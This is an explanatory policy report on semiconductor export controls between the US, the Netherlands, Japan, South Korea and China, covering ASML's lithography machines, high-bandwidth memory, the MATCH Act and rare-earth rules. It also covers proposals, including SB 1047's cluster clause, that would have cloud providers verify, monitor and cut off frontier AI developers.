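A chipmaker without EUV machines can print finer patterns by exposing the wafer several times and fitting new lines between the old ones. SMIC makes Huawei's 7-nanometre chips this way. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory produces fewer working chips, and each costs more.

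EUV light is very hard to make and steer. ASML's machine drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, which turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. Each mirror reflects about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it. After eleven reflections, about 2 per cent (0.7^11) is left to print the chip.

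ASML's monopoly has partly American origins. In the late 1990s a consortium led by Intel worked on EUV with US national laboratories, and the US government let ASML join but kept Japanese companies out. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, later gave up on the technology. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years turning EUV into a product, with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. In 2013 it bought Cymer, the Californian maker of the light source.

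A competitor would have to reproduce the work of Zeiss and Cymer as well as ASML's own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for making them.

### From a lapsed licence to a three-country understanding

ASML needs a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to China because the technology is on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. The Dutch government granted such a licence in 2018, reportedly for a machine that SMIC had ordered. The US government wanted to stop the sale but could not block it directly because American parts made up too little of the machine's value, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*,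 an opinion newsletter piece by Amuse on X. American officials instead showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019 before ASML had shipped anything, and no EUV machine has gone to China since.

Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which relays reporting by the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

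The US rules of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories but did not bind ASML or Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker. American companies therefore lost sales that foreign rivals could pick up. In late January 2023, the US, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in Washington that they never published. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules.

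Even after the understanding, the United States claimed authority in October 2023 over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government extended its own controls to both models and took over the licensing. Amuse on X cites this as proof that negotiation works, though the Dutch moved only after Washington had imposed the restriction.

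Chinese buyers stocked up between announcements and deadlines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024, according to the company's annual reports. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the share fell to 29.1 per cent in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026.

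### The December 2024 rule and its exemption

By late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign equipment that depended on American technology. It responded with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which contains two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers certain advanced equipment bound for Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The other covers a wider range of equipment for companies that BIS has marked on the Entity List as involved in advanced chipmaking.

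Under the Huawei version, BIS asked whether a foundry had used American-derived equipment to make a chip. Under the new versions, it also asks whether a chip-making machine's own components came from a factory that uses such equipment. A single such component, such as a control chip, brings a foreign machine under US law. BIS says that American-derived equipment is so common in chip factories that a supplier should presume the test is met whenever a machine contains any chip. Modern lithography machines contain many chips. BIS also removed the de minimis exemption for covered machines that contain a chip of American origin.

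This formally gave Washington the authority over ASML that it had lacked in 2019, but BIS largely chose not to use it. A supplier in one of 33 listed countries, which include the Netherlands and Japan, does not need a US licence for the advanced equipment unless its parent company is in China or another embargoed country. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list, but a supplier in an unlisted country is also exempt from the advanced-equipment rule if that country has adopted equivalent controls.

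BIS explains that the listed governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority to control" the key equipment. A government can meet this condition without imposing controls as strict as America's, so it could let its companies do business that BIS forbids American companies to do.

The exemption makes sense as a division of labour. Dutch customs officers can stop a machine at Schiphol airport, while BIS can only punish ASML after the machine has left. BIS could do so by cutting off the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego, but Intel, Micron and TSMC's factory in Arizona depend on the machines that use them. Leaving enforcement to the Dutch also let the US avoid finding out whether ASML would obey an American order that the Dutch government opposed. US control over ASML is strong as long as the Dutch agree with the aim, but it is largely untested when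 they don't.

BIS tried to confine the rule to advanced chips, and concedes that targeted controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones. For example, a company may make advanced chips in one building and ordinary chips next door. BIS treats each building as a separate factory, but if a physical connection lets production run between them, the supplier must presume that both make advanced chips.

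### High-bandwidth memory

The same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China's AI chips need and which its own companies were not yet making in quantity. BIS measures it by memory bandwidth density, meaning the data a stack can move per second divided by its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres:

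819 ÷ 110 ≈ 7.4.

Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit. BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth alone because chip designers could have avoided a bandwidth limit by using more small, slow stacks.

A Chinese company needs a licence to receive HBM anywhere in the world, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. This rule does not cover memory already attached to a processor, because the limits on processors apply to the finished chip. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which contains HBM, for another four months. American and allied companies can also send some slower HBM to packaging plants in China that such companies own and run, provided they track every stack.

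South Korea has no exemption. SK Hynix and Samsung use American-derived equipment, which brings their memory under US law, and the US did not leave the licensing to South Korea as it had left ASML's to the Netherlands. Samsung had more to lose because it sold more HBM to China, while SK Hynix sold most of its output to Nvidia. The restriction probably works without South Korea's consent because both companies, like TSMC when it dropped Huawei, need American equipment and have plenty of other customers.

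The restriction was slow to have an effect because Chinese companies had again stockpiled memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated in 2025 that China had obtained about 13 million stacks before the restriction, mostly from Samsung. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each.

BIS also changed its definition of an advanced memory chip to make it harder for China to produce its own HBM. This definition determines which Chinese factories can receive equipment. The old definition was based on the spacing of the lines on a chip, so a factory could stay within the limit and still store much more data by stacking layers, as HBM does. BIS replaced it with limits on the size of each memory cell and the amount of data per square millimetre.

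### Servicing and the MATCH Act

Chip-making machines already in China need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies service even machines they can no longer sell there. A ban on new sales limits how fast China's chip industry can grow, whereas ending servicing would gradually reduce the output of its existing factories.

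Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to remove the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main restrictions in the House bill. The first would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. The second would bar equipment and servicing for the factories, subsidiaries and affiliates of five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) without a licence, which the government would refuse by default. An earlier draft also banned exports of a type of etching machine to all of China, but the sponsors dropped that provision.

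These restrictions are much broader than the 2024 rule. Hua Hong mostly makes older kinds of chips for cars and appliances, and the bill would cover its factories whether or not they could produce anything useful for AI.

The bill would give allied governments a deadline to adopt equivalent controls, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply US law to their companies. In the Senate version the deadline is 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. Before applying US law, officials would have to find that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would harm national security. Amuse on X reports that the House version allows 240 days and forbids a waiver for allied rules that have less practical effect than the American ones. Under either version, the 2024 exemption would depend on whether allies had adopted equivalent controls, rather than on BIS's judgement.

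By early December the bill was close to becoming law, though Congress had yet to vote on the final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The sponsors made one concession to ASML and other toolmakers, which would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so.

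The Dutch government went along with earlier restrictions but opposes this one as an infringement of its sovereignty. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said while visiting Beijing in November that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. The trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do" and that Europe was considering countermeasures, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

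ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing machines in China, but IO+ reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The company could also face conflicting laws. Under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. If the United States ordered ASML not to repair a machine in Shanghai, the company could be punished in China for obeying or in the United States for sending an engineer.

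Jetten and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, both argue that stricter limits would speed up China's development of its own machines. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, and China was already spending heavily to replace foreign equipment while ASML was free to service it. IO+ reports a more specific objection, that Chinese companies denied maintenance might take their DUV machines apart to modify and copy them. They could already do that with a few of their 300 machines, so the bill would mainly give them more reason to. But losing servicing would affect every advanced factory in China within a few years at most, because none can yet get equivalent machines in volume from a Chinese supplier.

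### China's rare-earth rules and the US affiliates rule

China has its own sole-supplier position in rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, motors and lasers, including those in chip-making equipment. It dominates the processing of the heavier ones. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets made from them.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. Companies outside China would need permission from its commerce ministry to export foreign-made goods containing controlled Chinese rare earths above a very low threshold. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* gives the threshold as 0.1 per cent of the item's value. Foreign goods made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths would also need permission, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe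 restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

These two tests closely resemble the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, but the Chinese content threshold is far stricter. For a machine worth $200 million, the US threshold of 25 per cent would be $50 million of American content, while the Chinese threshold would be $200,000 of rare earths. A machine full of precision motors could plausibly contain that much.

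The ministry would have refused licences for military users. It would have decided case by case on materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or the equipment that produces those chips. A Dutch company shipping a machine to TSMC, or to Intel in Arizona, might have needed permission from Beijing. Enforcement abroad would have been the hardest part, as with the American rules, but China could have stopped supplying magnets to any company that ignored its rules.

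The announcement came ten days after BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies on the list. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS adds their stakes together, so one listed company with 30 per cent and another with 20 per cent are enough. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a listed company could hold 49 per cent of a business and appoint its whole board without bringing that business under it.

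BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare it only 245 licence applications, according to the Federal Register. That figure is a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop, because a supplier that finds a customer has a listed shareholder can refuse the sale instead of applying for a licence.

The American affiliates rule quickly helped to cause a shortage of car parts in countries that had no say in it. The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, because BIS had listed its Chinese parent group in December 2024. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing fears that its owner would move its technology to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and several carmakers had to cut production.

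Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The United States suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China also temporarily lifted its ban on selling gallium and some other chip materials to American buyers. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) notes that those materials returned to China's standard licensing and were still controlled.

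All three suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and both governments extended them at the last moment.

| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rules on rare earths and battery materials | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
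| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | Not suspended | In force |

Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says that BIS left the affiliates rule unchanged, so it will return automatically unless the agency acts again. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China gave no details beyond the new date when it extended its suspension of the rare-earth rules. The affiliates rule and the rare-earth rules are suspended until the day the wider trade truce expires, while the suspension of the gallium ban runs 17 days longer. The two sides were still negotiating to extend the truce. Washington made those talks harder on 25 November by announcing plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports.

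The exchange is good evidence that a supplier country can force the United States to withdraw a restriction. BIS had presented the affiliates rule as closing a gap in national security controls, but the government withdrew it within six weeks. China conceded less, because it kept the April licensing system and could still use it to slow deliveries to particular buyers.

### Could allied suppliers restrict American developers?

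American AI developers depend on the same foreign companies that the US government wants to keep from supplying China. Jetten has pointed out that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China need Europe. Each of the main supplier countries has a law it could use to withhold goods from American buyers, though doing so would also hurt that country.

| Government | What it could withhold | Main legal basis | What it would put at risk |
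|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines, parts and servicing | EU Dual-Use Regulation | American light sources and other parts for ASML |
| Taiwan | Processors and servers | Foreign Trade Act | Most of TSMC's revenue, and US military support |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Foreign Trade Act | US permission to equip Korean-owned factories in China |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, chip-making tools | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Export sales and the US alliance |

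The Netherlands could do little alone. A general EU authorisation lets companies ship most dual-use goods to the United States, and the European Commission, not the Dutch government, can remove a country from it. A member state may add its own controls on public security grounds, as the Netherlands did when it restricted DUV machines in 2023. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in 2023, allows export restrictions against a country that uses trade measures to force a policy on a member state. The MATCH Act's deadline could arguably count as such coercion, but a qualified majority of EU governments would have to agree.

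OpenAI and Anthropic do not buy lithography machines. A ban on shipments to the United States would hurt Intel and Micron first. TSMC's factories in Taiwan would keep making processors for American developers with the machines they already have. To affect a developer, the Dutch government would have to make TSMC promise not to use ASML's machines for particular customers. EU law has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so the promise would have to be a condition of each new licence or service contract.

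Taiwan could act faster and more precisely, because it exports the finished processors. It already keeps a list of foreign organisations that need permits to receive strategic goods, and added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. That September it announced permit requirements for chips bound for South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office, and suspended them two days later to allow talks. The legal procedure would be much the same for an American developer, but the consequences would differ, because North American customers provided about 70 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an invasion by China.

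South Korea's position in memory is nearly as strong. SK Hynix has about 57 per cent of the HBM market, and the concentration index given earlier implies that Samsung and the American company Micron have a little over a fifth each. A Korean ban would remove almost four fifths of the supply. Micron could not make up the difference soon, and it has produced most of its own HBM in Taiwan and Japan. Korean law lets the government restrict trade with a partner that places unfair burdens on Korean commerce. But Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission to import this equipment with approvals that it has to renew every year, so it could respond to a Korean ban within months by refusing to renew them.

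Japan has used such a chokepoint against another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences to export three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought almost entirely from Japanese companies. Samsung and SK Hynix never had to stop production. They found other sources and helped Korean companies make purer hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, and Japanese producers permanently lost much of that market. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Hydrogen fluoride is far easier to replace than an EUV machine or a TSMC factory, so American buyers would fare worse than the Koreans did. But a government that took a similar step could also cause its own suppliers to lose business, as Japan's did.

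Allied governments could more easily stop helping the United States. The Dutch government could approve more of ASML's applications to sell DUV machines to China without withholding anything from an American company. The European Commission could also add the MATCH Act to the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The United States would then have to enforce its claimed jurisdiction over machines containing American-derived chips against a supplier that EU law forbids to comply.

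## Proposals to make domestic cloud providers check and cut off AI developers

Export controls restrict foreign customers but don't limit what an American developer can train in an American data centre. Some researchers and legislators want domestic cloud providers to act as a check on American developers, much as banks do on money launderers. A company that rents out enough computing power to train a frontier model would have to find out who its customer is, keep records and be able to cut the customer off. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to require this, but the governor vetoed it. A federal proposal from the same year covers only foreign customers.

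### Treating cloud companies like banks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed giving cloud providers duties similar to those of US banks. Banks must establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious transactions. Cloud providers' duties would apply to any customer whose total computing passed a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would collect the names of the customer's directors and owners, check them against government registers, and ask what the computing was for. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

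Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can tell when a customer is approaching the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. A regulator could also order a provider to pause or end service to anyone who broke the scheme's rules.

The banking rules also had problems. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements and few banks followed them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers responded by splitting large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. By 2022 American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance. Egan and Heim expect a computing scheme to cost far less, because only a few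 providers and customers work at the scale it would cover. They think most customers will either stay far below the computing threshold or clearly exceed it.

Heim and colleagues expanded the idea into four roles for a provider. It would protect models from theft, keep records that investigators could use after an accident, verify what developers tell the government, and enforce the rules by refusing service. For example, it could withhold a large cluster until a developer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. These duties would supplement the rules for developers.

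Cloud companies already cut off customers on their own authority. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler for breaking Amazon's terms of service by leaving up violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. But Parler was a small account, and a provider would lose far more by cutting off a leading AI developer, whose contracts are worth billions of dollars.

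Heim and colleagues argue that working through providers reduces the regulator's workload because each provider serves several AI companies. This saves little work at the frontier, where there are about as many large providers as leading developers. The better argument is that providers' records give the government evidence that the developer did not write.

### What a provider can see

A provider has good information about how much computing a customer uses but little about why. The table is based on the survey by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers.

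| Information | What it shows | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Partly |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing a training run could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Signs of training or of serving users | Usually | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
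| Activity of each chip and its memory | A closer count of operations | Some providers | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, data and model | What the customer is building | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing records are enough to rule some things out. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Even if every chip ran at its peak 8-bit speed of roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the total would be

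10,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

The provider therefore knows that no training run on those chips reached 10^26 operations that month, but not whether the customer did one large run, did fifty small ones, or just ran a chatbot.

To tell these apart, Heim and colleagues suggest looking at patterns of use. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular traffic between them and exchanges little data with the internet. In one experiment they cite, software identified which of ten kinds of AI model was running with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers mostly do such experiments with workloads they run themselves, on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. If a provider screened 1,000 workloads and five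 were frontier training runs, that error rate would produce about 50 false alarms and five correct ones.

Training has also changed since Heim and colleagues wrote. Developers now put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating answers is inference, so from the outside this training looks more like serving users than older training did. Heim and colleagues expected such changes and said providers would have to keep updating their methods.

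A cloud provider cannot tell from patterns of power use whether a customer is building a tutor or a cyberweapon. To verify the training data or the result of a safety test without reading the customer's code and data, the provider would need a technique called confidential computing. The customer uses a protected area on a chip such as the H100 to prove a chosen fact about its work without revealing the rest. In 2024 the technique's developers had not yet shown that it worked for this purpose in ordinary commercial use. A law can therefore reasonably require cloud providers to act on the size of a customer's work, but not yet on how dangerous the work is.

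### The cluster clause of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mostly regulated developers, including with a shutdown duty of their own, but one section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines that can train AI, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, this comes to

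10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s.

Unlike TPP, this measure ignores bit length. The limit would be about 101,000 H100s if counted in 16-bit operations, though the words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the chip's fastest speed.

The bill's main target was a "covered model", trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 40,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 72 days, but a data centre of that size would be too small to count as a computing cluster under the bill. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same cluster limit, and Heim and colleagues noted that the limit would exclude some clusters able to train frontier models.

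The cost condition would have narrowed the bill further as computing became cheaper. At the same efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.44 an hour. If the market price fell below that, a model would need more than 10^26 operations to be covered. The bill adjusted the $100 million for inflation but not for falling computing prices.

When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing again. It also had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from, keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request. Companies could supply corporate contact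 details instead of an employee's, which partly addressed the privacy objection.

The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. This applied to a chatbot already serving the public as well as to a training run, and the wording did not limit it to covered models. But the clause did not specify when the operator had to shut anything down, and it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against someone who broke the law. If only the developer had broken it, it is unclear whether the court could have made the operator cut the developer off.

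Under SB 1047, an operator could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The maximum first fine was 0.05 per cent of the price of a $100 million training run, while a supplier that breaks US export controls can owe twice the value of the transaction. Such small fines gave providers little reason to refuse lawful customers, but also little financial reason to make the checks thorough.

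Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that rules based on model size could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules to take account of where people used a system and what decisions it made. He mentioned the bill's duties for computing providers but raised no separate objection to them.

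Egan and Heim had already accepted that a size threshold would miss some dangerous models. They argued that checking everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful, and they would leave smaller models to other safeguards. The case for a size threshold is even stronger for a cloud provider, which can measure size but could not apply Newsom's test without looking at what its customers were doing.

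In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Legislature kept the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but dropped the duties on private cluster operators.

### The federal proposal for foreign customers

The federal proposal began as a measure against hackers who rent American servers for attacks and move on before investigators can identify them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out both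 orders.

Providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same. After an investigation, the department could also make providers bar or restrict the accounts of a foreign customer with a record of malicious cyber activity, or of customers from a country where many people used American services for such attacks. Heim and colleagues point out that both powers depend on past misuse. Neither would stop a foreign customer with a clean record from training a model that might be dangerous later.

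For overseeing frontier AI, the proposal covers both too much and too little. Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick write in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of cloud infrastructure includes services that speed up websites or translate web addresses. A provider would have to check a Canadian who rents a server for a blog, but not an American company training the largest model in the world. Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024) reports that BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked the Commerce Department to change the proposal. Earlier commenters had warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers and that skilled hackers would get past identity checks. The department offered exemptions to providers that followed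 good security practices.

The proposal has not become law, as far as public records show. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents run from Georgetown University, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed but not final, based on text collected in March 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks have a firmer basis because they rest on Trump's own 2021 order. The November 2026 rule on rented chips covers data centres abroad, not domestic ones.

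### Thresholds that age and training runs that split

Egan and Heim want government and industry to review their proposed threshold regularly, because a fixed one goes out of date. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it, since developers could reach a dangerous capability with less computing, and better defences against misuse would be a reason to raise it. SB 1047 told a state agency to update the thresholds for models every year from 2027, but not the threshold for computing clusters. The bill would therefore have covered smaller data centres with each new generation of chips. About 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which are more than twice as fast as the H100, would have passed the limit.

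Developers could also avoid the checks by splitting a training run among several providers, as bank customers split transactions to stay below reporting thresholds. Heim and colleagues reply that each generation of frontier models needs roughly ten times as much computing power as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above today's models, a developer would have to divide its next training run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Few providers have that much capacity, and coordinating so many would be slow and expensive.

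That reply is convincing only while the threshold is far below the largest training runs. If regulators raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, as they would to spare smaller developers, a developer could split a run 80 per cent above it between just two providers and stay below it at each. OpenAI already rents from at least five clouds for ordinary business reasons, so dividing its work would not look suspicious.

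Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days requires about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. If a developer trains with one provider for 45 days and another for the next 45, each sees the full rate and can report it. If the developer splits the work evenly between both for all 90 days, each sees only half the rate, and they would have to compare records to notice.

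Competitors that exchange information about customers may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what it would allow, and note that US agencies have accepted well-designed schemes for sharing information about cyber threats. Two companies could also use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

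Egan and Heim answer the wider privacy objection by saying that the scheme needs only information providers already hold for billing. Heim and colleagues add that providers could keep most records to themselves and report to the government only when they had reason to suspect a violation. The scheme would affect few private individuals, since hardly any rent tens of thousands of chips. But the records could reveal the size and timing of a developer's next training run, which are valuable secrets, and the provider keeping those records may be a rival.

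### Providers that own, fund or compete with their customers

Heim and colleagues' definition of a provider includes developers that own their data centres, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so these companies would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues accept that a company has little reason to report its own violations, and they suggest direct government inspections and whistleblower schemes. They compare the problem to that of corporations that own banks. Their answer is reasonable, but it gives up the independent intermediary that made the proposal attractive, because a government inspector in Meta's data centre would be regulating the developer directly.

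A cloud provider that is a separate company from the developer isn't necessarily independent of it either. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the developer restructured in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14 per cent of it in early 2025. If such a provider stops the developer's training run, it gives up the rent and reduces the value of its stake in the developer.

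A cloud provider that competes with its customer has an incentive to investigate more than necessary. If the law required Google to investigate unusual training runs by Anthropic, which rents its chips, Google could use its questions to delay Anthropic's models and learn how Anthropic trains them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust law, reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers already gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information.

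Heim and colleagues recognise the risk of collusion and propose outside audits, licences for large providers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. They also suggest using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. Audits could catch a provider that falsified its records, but they would be less useful against one that treated a rival's ordinary training run as suspicious, because it could say it was being careful. A safer design would have the provider record usage and carry out orders, while a public agency decided whom to investigate or cut off.

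### How far California could reach

The cluster clause did not specify where a cluster had to be. California courts presume that a state law applies only within California unless it clearly provides otherwise, so they might have applied the clause only to clusters in the state. It would then have missed much of the industry, including the data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Texas and that xAI runs in Tennessee.

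If the clause did apply to other states, a provider could have challenged it under the US Constitution, which limits how far a state may burden trade between states. In the closest precedent, from 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs elsewhere. The court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how people do business in other states.

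That decision is of limited help to California, because the pork law applied to sales in California. The court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions between outsiders with no connection to the state. Renting a cluster in Texas to a Texan developer would probably count as such a transaction. California would have a better case if the customer were OpenAI or Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Its safest course would be to copy the pork law and forbid companies to offer Californians any model trained without the required checks, but that would put the duty back on the developer.

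Since the veto, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, has argued that many state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate trade. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, partly on that ground. A new cluster clause would probably face a federal lawsuit before any provider had to comply with it.

### Whether Washington could order a provider to drop an American developer

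Existing federal powers over cloud companies are strongest when the customer is foreign. Egan and Heim thought a president could create their scheme by executive order, though covering companies that use their own chips would probably require a new one. By 2024, Heim and colleagues had concluded that overseeing domestic customers would probably need new legislation.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. An American cloud company's contract with an American developer would ordinarily meet neither condition if the concern was that the developer's model was unsafe.

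The government could try to rely on the developer's foreign investors, such as SoftBank, a Japanese company that owns shares in OpenAI. Courts have sometimes read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois because the money was meant for people abroad. But the government would still have to identify a foreign threat, and owning shares in a company does not mean owning its computing contracts. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in February 2026, holding that a power to "regulate" imports did not let the president impose tariffs.

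The Defense Production Act applies to domestic companies. Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers report large training runs and owners report large computing clusters. Heim and colleagues say those powers suit surveys of an industry better than continuous monitoring, and they found no clear way for the government to check what companies report.

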